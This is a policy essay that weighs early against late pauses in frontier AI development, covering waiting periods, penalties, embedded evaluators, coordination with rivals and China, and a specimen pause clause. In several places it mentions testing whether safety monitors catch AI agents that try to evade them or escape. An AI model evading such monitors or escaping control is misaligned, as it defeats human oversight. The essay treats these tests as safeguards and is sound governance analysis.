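Researchers can't study a fault that no existing model has. For example, they can't learn much about how a model might pursue a hidden aim for weeks by studying one that loses track of a plan after ten minutes. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, objects that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Davidson thinks pausing shortly after GPT-4's release would have achieved almost nothing useful.

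Capable models can also do safety research, as Anthropic's agents did in its April trial. A developer that paused before such agents existed would have had only its human staff to do this work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith considers human researchers too scarce and too slow, and thinks a pause should mainly provide time for automated safety research. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

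This was a good argument against pausing in 2023. It is weaker now, because during a pause developers would have the models that ran Anthropic's trial and found the flaws in OpenAI's research systems. Some of the most urgent work, such as securing those systems and monitoring what agents do in them, doesn't need a stronger model.

Dickens replies that AI able to speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and probably by more. Progress in capabilities is easier to measure, and AI tends to do best on tasks with measurable results. This would hardly matter during a pause that every developer observed, because capabilities research would have stopped, but it does matter in the months before a late pause.

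For instance, if AI doubles the speed of capabilities research for a year but speeds up safety research by only a fifth, capabilities advance by what used to take 24 months and safety by what used to take 14.4. Safety ends the year 9.6 months further behind. A six-month pause then adds 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 months of safety work, less than the 9.6 months it lost. If AI had doubled the speed of both, safety would have kept up during the year and gained 12 months on capabilities during the pause.

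There is little evidence on which of these is closer to the truth. Safety's larger share of the computing power in Anthropic's AI-driven research in July suggests that automation can help safety at least as readily as capabilities when a company chooses to use it that way. But computing power measures only how much effort went into the research, not how much it achieved.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours a late pause for a different reason. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 paper in which Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives, some of them lose that chance with each year of delay. On Carlsmith's reading, Bostrom would accept a slowdown of at most a few years, once developers had the most advanced systems they could make safe. In this model, the case for waiting depends on how quickly research reduces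 the danger, so even a 99 per cent risk of disaster doesn't justify waiting if the risk isn't falling.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the same paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Carlsmith accepts the structure of the model but gives future generations much more weight. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. On these figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for at least the first few years, when it would deal with the easiest problems.

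A six-month pause would not need to lower the risk by more than half a point, and either an early or a late pause might do that. Bostrom's reasoning favours whichever six months would lower the risk most. However, Carlsmith mentions a reason to pause earlier. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build, the world may be more dangerous during a later pause.

### Limited time and limited support

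Grace describes a common belief that there is a stock of "pausing credit", perhaps enough for a few months, and that an early pause would waste it. One of her readers pointed out that for a developer that pauses alone, this credit is its lead over competitors. He added that he knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only a few months.

An international pause would have a time limit too, though a looser one. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the leading developers made no progress and algorithms kept improving elsewhere at that rate, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. If the pause began before AI could help much with safety,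 most of that time might be spent on slow human research.

But the limit also gets shorter after automation. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the project with a tenth of the computing power would need only about 13 months. Dickens adds that inspectors would find such a project harder to detect, because one person in a garage with access to the latest model might by then be able to do research that used to take a team of PhDs.

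Political support may grow with time. Visible harm from models would persuade people who are not persuaded by forecasts, and Dickens himself thinks that job losses could create enough support for a pause to outweigh the commercial pressure against one. A late trigger is also easier to adopt. Under the if-then form that Karnofsky set out in 2024, a developer gives up nothing on the day it signs, so even one that considers the danger remote can agree.

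Grace replies that waiting until everyone is confident that models are dangerous means starting very late, because stopping takes a while and development continues in the meantime. One of her readers listed the steps needed to stop: building support, working out how to track chips, negotiating, negotiating again after the first round fails, and waiting perhaps two years for the agreement to take effect. Another thought the American government could get 80 per cent of the way by telling the big laboratories to stop, and cited its recent controls on Anthropic's model Fable as evidence that it could move fast. A third answered that restricting public use without restricting development may be worse than doing nothing.

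The delay is mostly a problem for governments. OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately after the Hugging Face breach, so a company could act quickly on its own late trigger if it wanted to. It is harder to know whether it would want to, and Dickens expects commercial pressure to grow as AI becomes more valuable. A reader asked him how a public share sale would affect this. Anthropic has since had one, and its new shareholders were content with a six-week delay, but that doesn't show how they would react to a year-long one.

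### False alarms

If a pause ends without a disaster, people may conclude that it was unnecessary, even if it prevented one. Davidson worries that a pause now would produce nothing concretely useful and so make a later pause less likely, although he accepts that it could also have the opposite effect.

Grace thinks an early pause would greatly raise the chance of a later one. Many people who would like AI to slow down believe that nobody can slow it, and seeing it happen once would change their minds. An early pause would also give officials and developers practice. She argues that nobody should try something so important for the first time when it has to work.

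Her readers compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic. One doubted that the world was better prepared for the next pandemic than in 2020, because the restrictions had left many people hostile to such measures. Others replied that a pause in AI research would barely disrupt most people's lives, unlike lockdowns, which disrupted nearly everyone's, and that pandemic vaccine programmes had provided useful experience. One reader thought an early pause that let China catch up, or did little to reduce any immediate risk, was about as likely to help a later pause as to hurt it.

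OpenAI's record in 2026 gives Grace some support. The company stopped part of its training in August and more of it in September, and the second halt ended with a list of flaws that it had found and fixed. A result like that answers Davidson's worry better than a general appeal to caution would. But an incident prompted each halt, so neither was a false alarm, and we can't tell from them how the public would respond to one.

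A developer can reduce the damage from a false alarm by saying in advance what it will do during the pause. If it promises only to make AI safe, almost any outcome will look like failure. It could instead promise to test whether its monitors catch agents that try to evade them, so that the public can judge the pause by whether the test happened.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Developers that keep buying chips during a pause can use them all at once when it ends, so their next model may be far stronger than their last. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that a temporary pause could make a sudden jump in capability more likely for this reason.

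The size of the jump depends mainly on how long the pause lasts. Combining the 3.3-fold yearly growth in chips that Cunningham and colleagues cite with the eight-month halving in Carlsmith's essay gives the growth in effective computing power:

six months: 3.3^0.5 × 2^(6/8) ≈ 1.8 × 1.7 ≈ 3

three years: 3.3^3 × 2^(36/8) ≈ 36 × 23 ≈ 800

After a six-month pause, a developer could jump roughly to where it would have been without the pause. It would skip only a few models that it could otherwise have studied. After a three-year pause, it could skip several generations. Both estimates probably overstate the jump, because investors may not pay for chips that can't be used for training, and Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause reduces capabilities research and the computing power available for experiments.

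One critic of the essay agreed that a jump would be more likely if developers stopped for a while and then faced no limits. Developers could instead restart gradually. If a developer tripled its effective computing power at each step and tested the resulting model before the next step, the 800-fold increase would take about six steps.

Chips would also accumulate during a late pause, so the objection depends more on how long a pause lasts than on when it starts. It is still somewhat stronger against an early pause, because growing hardware can then undo more of the delay.

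### Losing influence by pausing alone

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace. One response is to stay in front for as long as possible, then use the whole lead for safety work just before models become dangerous. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The alternative, which he calls dropping out of the race, is to slow down or stop even though it means falling behind.

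A developer that uses its lead for safety work has only as much time as the lead provides, which may be little if every careful developer is racing to get ahead. A developer that drops out of the race can devote more of its resources to safety research and share the results, though its rivals may still build the dangerous models.

Dickens doubts that any developer would give up its lead to pause when the time came. Stopping would mean a certain loss of profit, while continuing would risk a disaster that somebody else might cause even if the developer stopped. He expects this pressure to bias the developer's judgement of the risk towards continuing. The objection counts against any plan to pause at the last moment, but it applies less to a small early pause, which would lose the developer less profit.

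How much influence an early pause loses depends on whether rivals would join it. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent, and if the other does, it is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, the risk is 10 per cent. When the other country is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. When it is not, the choice depends on how you value the outcomes. Let a surviving world led by your country be worth 1, and a surviving world in which neither country rushed be worth *m*. Going slowly is better if:

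0.9 × *m* > 0.5, so *m* > 0.56

A country that values the shared outcome at more than about 56 per cent of its own victory should therefore hold back as long as its rival does. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side's expectations about the other can be self-fulfilling. Carlsmith, crediting Karnofsky, also notes a less hopeful case in which one side doesn't believe in the danger and would rush whatever the others did. Against a rival like that, a careful developer does lose influence by pausing, whether early or late.

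### The same six months at two dates

The earlier model of a developer four months ahead of its only rival, which never pauses, can show how these considerations combine. Half of the developer's original pace comes from hardware growth, which continues during a pause, and half from its own research, which stops. Automation triples the research half, which doubles the total pace. That increase is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

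If the leader pauses for six months before AI research is automated, it still makes three months of progress because its hardware keeps growing, so it reaches the automation level three months late. It is then only one month ahead of its rival. Once both have accelerated, that one-month lead is worth two months of progress at the old pace.

If the leader pauses for six months when it reaches the automation level, it again makes three months of progress, instead of the 12 it would otherwise have made. The rival reaches the same level in month 4 and is four months of progress past it by month 6, so the leader restarts one month behind. Without the pause, the leader would have been eight months ahead.

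The late pause therefore delays the leader's later models by 4.5 months (nine months of progress at double speed), compared with three months for the early pause. It also gives safety researchers better AI to work with. If AI speeds up their work by a factor of *s*, the late pause adds as much safety work as they would do in 4.5 × *s* months without AI.

| | Pause before acceleration | Pause after acceleration |
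|---|---|---|
| Delay to the leader's later models | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Safety work gained, at the human pace | 3 months | 4.5 × *s* months |
| Position afterwards, at the old pace | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| Political support | Danger less evident, but less money at stake | Danger and job losses more evident, but stronger commercial opposition |
| Chance that the developer completes it (invented) | 60 per cent | 30 per cent |

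Multiplying the safety work by the chance of getting it gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 months for the early pause and 0.3 × 4.5 × *s* = 1.35 × *s* for the late one. The late pause therefore has the higher expected benefit if AI speeds up safety research by more than a third (*s* above about 1.3), even though the developer is only half as likely to complete it. If the late pause had only a 10 per cent chance of being completed, AI would have to make safety research four times as fast for the two to be equal.

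Different assumptions can favor either date. A pause may help mainly by freeing staff and chips for safety, in which case all six months count at either date, and the speedup required for the late pause to be better rises from 1.3 to 2. But early research may not apply to later models. If only half of it did, the late pause would be better even if AI gave safety researchers no help. The comparison depends most on *s*, which is also one of its least certain numbers because nobody appears to have published a figure for it comparable to METR's estimate for capabilities.

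| Question | Answer that favours pausing early | Answer that favours pausing late |
|---|---|---|
| How much does AI speed up safety research? | Little, or much less than capabilities research | A great deal |
| Does early safety work apply to later models? | Mostly | Hardly |
| When do models become dangerous? | Before they speed up research much | Well after |
| How long does it take to arrange a pause? | Years | Days or weeks |
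| Does one pause make the next more likely? | Yes | No, it uses up support |

The right time to pause could depend entirely on when models become dangerous. If a model could cause a catastrophe before it sped up research much, a pause that began only once safety research was automated would come too late. By the end of 2026, Anthropic's models had probably helped to double the company's pace of progress without causing a catastrophe. This makes it less likely that models trained with current methods will become that dangerous before they speed up research, though a new training method could reverse the order.

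Much of the disagreement comes from how fast people expect events to move. Grace thinks that models are improving very fast and that stopping would be slow, so a plan to stop at the last moment would probably overshoot. Dickens allows that governments might take so long to prepare that AI would reach human level first, in which case his two dates would be the same. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he thinks improving algorithms could defeat a pause of decades. Davidson has taken the possibility of a tenfold acceleration seriously, but he objects to pausing soon because he thinks researchers would learn little. Bostrom thinks the speed of safety research matters more than the speed of capabilities progress.

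### A short early pause, or a slowdown

A developer could split its time, pausing for two months before acceleration and promising another four after it. With *s* at 1.33, each month of pausing adds half a month of safety work before acceleration and one month after it. A six-month pause taken entirely before acceleration then has the same expected benefit as one taken entirely after it, 1.8 months.

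The split does equally well if the early pause has no effect on the later one, with an expected benefit of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.8 months. If completing the early pause raises the chance of completing the later one to 40 per cent, as Grace would expect, the overall chance of completing the later pause becomes 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 36 per cent, and the expected benefit rises to about 2.0 months. If completing the early pause instead causes a backlash that lowers the chance of completing the later one to 20 per cent, the expected benefit falls to about 1.6 months.

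The example assumes that a developer is as likely to complete a two-month pause as a six-month one. In practice, the developer is more likely to complete the shorter pause, which favours the split. The early part of the split also does little harm if it turns out to be a false alarm.

Davidson prefers slowing down to stopping if the total delay is the same, because researchers could then deal with alignment problems as they arise. If we ignore hardware, a developer that works at half speed for a year falls as far behind as one that stops for six months. But during that year, its researchers see six months' worth of new models, each a modest step beyond the last. Slowing down also gives rivals longer to decide whether to do the same, because a four-month lead lasts eight months at half speed and four months during a full stop.

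A slowdown is harder to define than a pause. Anyone with access can see whether a training run has stopped, but judging whether a company is working at half its normal speed requires an error-prone estimate of that normal speed. A developer could avoid this problem by slowing down in ways outsiders can measure, such as limiting how much computing power each new model uses or waiting a fixed time between models.

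Carlsmith prefers conditions that apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to meet them and room to adjust if unapproved projects are catching up. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one big pause that solves the problem, after which the race resumes as before. An early trigger fits this arrangement as the first of several. The pause it starts would need to last only long enough to make the next model safe to build and study, not to make every later model safe.

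The conditions for resuming matter as much as those for stopping. One of Grace's readers shares antra's fear that a pause would never end, and points to the regulation of nuclear power. A fixed end date addresses this fear for a short early pause, but later pauses will probably need an open-ended condition for resuming.

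## Ways to make an early trigger hold

A developer keeps a promise to pause if the harm it avoids and the penalty for breaking the promise together at least equal what it gives up by pausing. An early trigger reduces that sacrifice, but probably only moderately, so it needs support from other measures. Laws and forfeits raise the penalty. Agreements with rivals reduce the sacrifice and also raise the harm avoided, because nobody else builds the same model a month later. Smaller obligations also reduce the sacrifice, though they usually prevent less harm. A government can also take the decision away from the developer, whose own estimates then matter much less.

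### Penalties and outside control

A penalty deters a developer only if somebody is likely to notice the breach:

expected penalty = chance that somebody notices × penalty

Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by breaking its promise to pause, and outsiders have a 40 per cent chance of noticing. A fine would then have to exceed $5 billion to deter it. If evaluators inside the company raised the chance to 80 per cent, a fine just over $2.5 billion would be enough. A fine fixed in dollars also deters less as automation raises the gain from carrying on, whereas a fine set as a share of revenue at least grows with the company.

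Developers can already face lawsuits for harm they cause. As Zvi reports with approval, Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with new AI laws, but doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety. Liability is especially weak support for an early pause because victims can sue only after the harm, and a developer that skips a pause may contribute to a disaster years later that no court could trace to that decision.

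New legal penalties may come too late for an early trigger. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects an enforceable rule to take four to six years from the start of the process. Even the American accounting law Sarbanes-Oxley took about eight months to pass after the energy company Enron collapsed. An agency then has to find money and staff, and then spend another 12 to 24 months writing rules. Congress could shorten this by putting a simple rule, such as a fixed number of days, into the law itself. But at Anthropic, the share of research that AI led rose from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

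In November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on capability. According to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, it would cover only frontier companies. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and again before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control.

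Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A regulator loses no revenue when a company stops, and it can weigh harm to everyone, so its decision doesn't depend on the developer's competitive position. The developer could still defy the order, but that choice would depend mainly on the penalty.

Amodei proposes that a qualified agency set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that cross them without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't suggest specific thresholds. As a hypothetical example, a developer might have to show that its monitors catch 99 per cent of test agents trying to escape before it could train a model above a certain capability score. If the agency set a low enough threshold for research automation, the law would contain an early trigger.

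Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the power to block, but in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) he prefers to limit capability by capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He thinks people can't avoid contested judgements about whether a model is safe enough while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A cap needs fewer of these judgements because inspectors can count chips and read logs, though they would still have to decide which jobs were research.

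Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a harsher response from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. Le Pogam argues that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, and that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. This is a serious objection to a broad power to block models, which officials could use to favour or punish particular companies. Amodei's answer is a well-defined administrative process. The objection is weaker against a fixed waiting period, because it leaves officials little to decide.

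Le Pogam also expects rules aimed at companies with many lawyers to let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei's outline would exempt small firms, but a firm trying to reach the frontier would face the full requirements just as it began to compete. Anthropic's lobbying is also worth watching, because Charlie Bullock of LawAI argues that it aims for minimal oversight, regardless of what Amodei writes in his essays. The draft bill that became public in October would have overridden state laws, according to Diario TI, but in the November essay Amodei asks for a federal minimum that states may exceed.

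### How a waiting period works

The speed limit in Amodei's outline is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, that an agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Safety work would be exempt.

Anthropic's 14-day version has the same exemption and applies to any new model that advances the frontier. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company can drop the rule without breaking a promise. Global News connects the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days with pressure from investors to release models that keep the company competitive. Amodei says even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

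A waiting period slows research without stopping it. Staff continue to work with the previous model, so the company loses only the extra speed that the new one would have provided. If the next model needs a fixed amount of research, each wait delays it by:

wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

Suppose each new model makes research 25 per cent faster than the last. A 60-day wait then delays the next model by 60 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.25) = 12 days. Over ten generations the delays total 120 days, compared with 600 if all research stopped during each wait. With a 14-day wait, the total is 28 days.

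Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which has more effect when the reaction is faster. Similarly, a 60-day wait delays the next model by 30 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, but by less if it raises the speed by only a quarter. As automation advanced, a developer would therefore lose more from each wait, and would have more reason to abandon the rule when it was doing the most good.

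### How much delay it buys

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might automate its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to one AI model after another, but not much longer, because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

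The AI Futures model follows a laboratory's effective compute as it rises towards the levels needed for various milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would choose over its human software engineers if it could keep only one of the two. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they used to place this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. They subtract one from the speedup and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, so a speedup of 2 would become 3 after one doubling and 5 after another.

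The model also includes research taste, an AI's skill in choosing and judging experiments. Research taste improves as AI progresses, which speeds up further progress. Computing power in the model grows by about 180 per cent a year regardless of AI progress. A waiting period interrupts the feedback through coding and research taste but doesn't change the growth in computing power.

One of Lifland's estimates is for the full automation of AI research, and the other is for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

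| Waiting period | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days later | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 for Lifland | 126 days later | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

The agreement between the two analyses is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the AI Futures Project's modelling and would share any fault in it. In *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the model assumes that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a result will matter in real applications. Without any pacing, it predicts AI able to do nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. If this judgement improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moves to June 2027. Changing this one assumption moves the forecast by 20 months,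 about five times the delay that Gould and Bostock attribute to a 60-day wait. The delay itself might be less sensitive to the assumption, since it is a difference between two runs of the same model.

Lifland's figures also favor the proposal because he assumes that the rule, starting in January 2027, covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

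In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not do this. They find that each day of waiting produces 2.6 days of delay under a 14-day rule but only 2.1 under a 60-day rule. At 2.1, a year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days, and the ratio might fall further as the wait grew. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

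A short waiting period can still delay dangerous capabilities more than some measures that look larger. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes them back by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The 14-day rule would do much more if Anthropic kept it throughout the period of automation. Lifland also values the rule as practice.

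### Closing the gaps in a waiting period

Any waiting period needs a starting date that outsiders can verify. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), the period starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash of the model, a short fingerprint calculated from its exact weights. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but the auditor can later use it to check whether the model in use is the one the developer registered.

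The wait in this scheme would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some faults take longer to appear, such as those in groups of agents or in work lasting weeks. The developer could keep training the model during the wait. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing. They could also save up better methods and apply them all at once afterwards.

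annawang's rule for deciding which models to cover would also prevent a developer from avoiding the wait through small steps. It compares each new version with the last model that completed a wait. Suppose the rule covers any model at least five points better on some index, and a developer improves its model by three points at a time. The first version escapes the rule, but the next is six points better than the last model to have waited, so it has to wait. A developer that wrongly claimed that a model was exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early, but only to respond to a specific incident.

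The exemption for safety work is a bigger loophole. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities research. Much research is hard to classify. For example, a method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful for building the next model. annawang allows only safety testing during the wait, which is easier to enforce but would prevent a new model from doing most safety research. A developer could instead register a list of its safety projects before training ended and run them on separate computers, so an auditor could check the work against the list.

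### What evaluators inside a company can do

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would verify that the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. So they could check most of what a waiting period requires, including when training ended, which jobs used the new model, and whether a sample of the exempt jobs was really safety work.

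Monitoring makes a breach more likely to be discovered, which raises the expected penalty. It can also make pausing less of a sacrifice, because a developer that knows its rivals have stopped has less reason to fear falling behind.

But an evaluator who works inside a company by invitation can't stop a training run, compel the company to share a document or publish a finding that the company insists on redacting. Zvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept in practice, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. At Anthropic, METR saw a great deal but could not publish its analysis of what might slow progress down.

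Laws that require reports have a related weakness. Zvi worries that a developer could meet the letter of such a law while revealing little. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei's comparison with bank supervision suggests a remedy. Bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its practices. An AI evaluator who found a breach could likewise report it to an agency with the power to stop the work.

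### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can easily promise to pause only if its rivals do the same, but such a promise may never take effect. Tech Trenches wrote that Anthropic's June offer to slow down together with every rival "never has to be kept", because one of them will never slow down. If there are five rivals and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. Requiring only four raises the chance to about 74 per cent, but leaves one company, perhaps the least careful, free to continue.

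A promise to pause only if every rival was already slowing down would not have taken effect in late 2026, because Google was still releasing frontier models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Google employee Logan Kilpatrick as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in September. The releases don't show that Google would refuse a joint pause.

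The developer could instead pause unconditionally for a short time, then extend the pause only if enough rivals stopped too. It would risk a few weeks of progress to find out whether they would. A visible first move like this might persuade a rival to slow down in the range where Fudenberg and Koh find that both racing and pacing are stable.

GovAI's 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, makes pausing mutual from the start. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. Researchers then analyse the danger, and work resumes only when the developers meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions of increasing strength: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor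 whose client developers all agree to stop if any of their models fails, and a legal duty to pause.

To make this an early trigger, developers would replace the tests for dangerous capabilities with signs of research automation. As soon as one developer showed those signs, they would all pause. This would prevent the trigger from being early for one developer but late for the industry, and the leading developer would keep its position.

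An agreement between competitors to stop work could break antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Companies might use a shared auditor to avoid direct talks, but if they had all agreed to obey it, a court could still treat the arrangement as collusion. A law or explicit permission from the government would be safer. Verifying a joint pause is also harder than verifying a single company's pause, because every member needs to trust the evidence about every other member.

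### China and an international agreement

Lifland mainly objects that an American slowdown can't gain enough time. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, even with AI's help, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and use the time to seek an international deal. If China seemed determined to race whatever the United States did, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

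The American lead over China is long enough to allow smaller measures. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The article adds two months because American companies keep their best models private for longer. Even if Chinese developers did not slow down, an American delay of 126 days would leave about three of the seven months.

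Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat if American progress slowed, because they would have less to follow. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. By itself, that should give the American laboratories a lead of roughly 13 months. Distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead. They also benefit from stolen secrets, from ideas that American companies have already shown to work, and from training data that becomes cheaper with time.

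Limits on computing power may also set a laboratory back less than they seem to, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. At 3.3-fold annual growth, a laboratory that gave up half its chips would have as many as it had about seven months earlier. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. But its estimates of the benefit from following American models are uncertain and rest partly on experiments by one Chinese company, DeepSeek.

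A pause of several years would need China's participation, and trust is too low to reach a complete agreement in one step. Governments could begin by exchanging reports of incidents, then declare and track large stocks of AI chips, then limit the size of training runs. Restrictions on research methods would probably have to come last, because inspectors would find them much harder to check than a building full of chips. Each stage would let both sides test the other's honesty before they gave up much. But if the stages took years, AI could automate research before the limits took effect. A quicker deal would have to begin with a temporary freeze and add most of the verification afterwards.

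The political will for such limits did not exist in late 2026. When Amodei proposed global coordination in September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline could serve as the first of the stages above, but it does not limit anyone's research.

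### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI proposed its own limits on the same day as Amodei's essay. It wants to cap how far superintelligence may surpass people, because it thinks even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if nobody understood it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says the cap could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds below the cap.

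OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which comes from the pretraining loss that Pachocki had proposed using a week earlier:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. More capable models usually have lower perplexity. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what models do.

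Developers can calculate perplexity before a model starts reinforcement learning or does any research, so a limit based on perplexity could take effect early. But perplexity doesn't capture gains from later training methods such as step-by-step reasoning, and results from different laboratories are hard to compare. Pachocki has acknowledged both problems, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

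| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | A qualified agency, under a law | Developers, by agreement |
| Measure | Capability thresholds, with no values proposed | Perplexity and other evaluations, with no values proposed |
| Condition for going further | Matching improvements in safety | Adequate safeguards, starting with monitorability |
| Who checks | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
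| Consequence of a breach | The government can block training or deployment | Not specified |

OpenAI's proposal would mainly reduce what a company gives up by pausing. OpenAI argues that a company that slows down alone can't know whether others have done the same, and that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. But the standards would need a verifier to show companies whether others had slowed down, and a sanction to raise the penalty for leaving. Amodei's proposal would address both needs if Congress passes it.

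### A specimen clause

The following clause combines several of these measures. Its numbers are illustrative, and a developer could adopt it before any law exists.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The trigger is met when AI leads at least 10 per cent of the developer's AI research, and the capabilities of its models, released or not, have grown over the past 12 months at least 1.3 times as fast as in a baseline year named in this clause. |
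| Judge | An independent evaluator with full access to the relevant records decides within 14 days of the end of each month. If the developer withholds a record that the evaluator needs, the trigger counts as met. |
| Scope | The developer stops training frontier models and stops using its newest model for capabilities research. It may sell existing models and carry out safety projects that it registered with the evaluator beforehand. |
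| Length | The pause lasts 30 days. The evaluator may extend it twice, by 30 days each time, but an extension ends if a close competitor has not accepted similar limits. |
| Exit | The pause ends once the developer's monitors have passed a published test of whether they catch agents that try to evade them, or when the permitted time runs out. Afterwards, each new frontier model waits 60 days before it helps with capabilities research. |
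| Penalty | The developer places 5 per cent of its annual revenue with a trustee and loses it to an independent safety fund if it breaks this clause. It may weaken the clause only after 12 months' notice. |

Anthropic's record in 2026 shows roughly when it would have met the trigger. If the pace of progress rose to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025, the 12-month average reached 1.3 by February. The share of research that AI led passed 10 per cent between April and June, depending on whether it grew in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve. The pause would have begun five to seven months before Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold. But by then progress had already been faster for at least six months, so the trigger would have come before Anthropic's own but still not truly early. It could be early for a developer that has automated less of its research.

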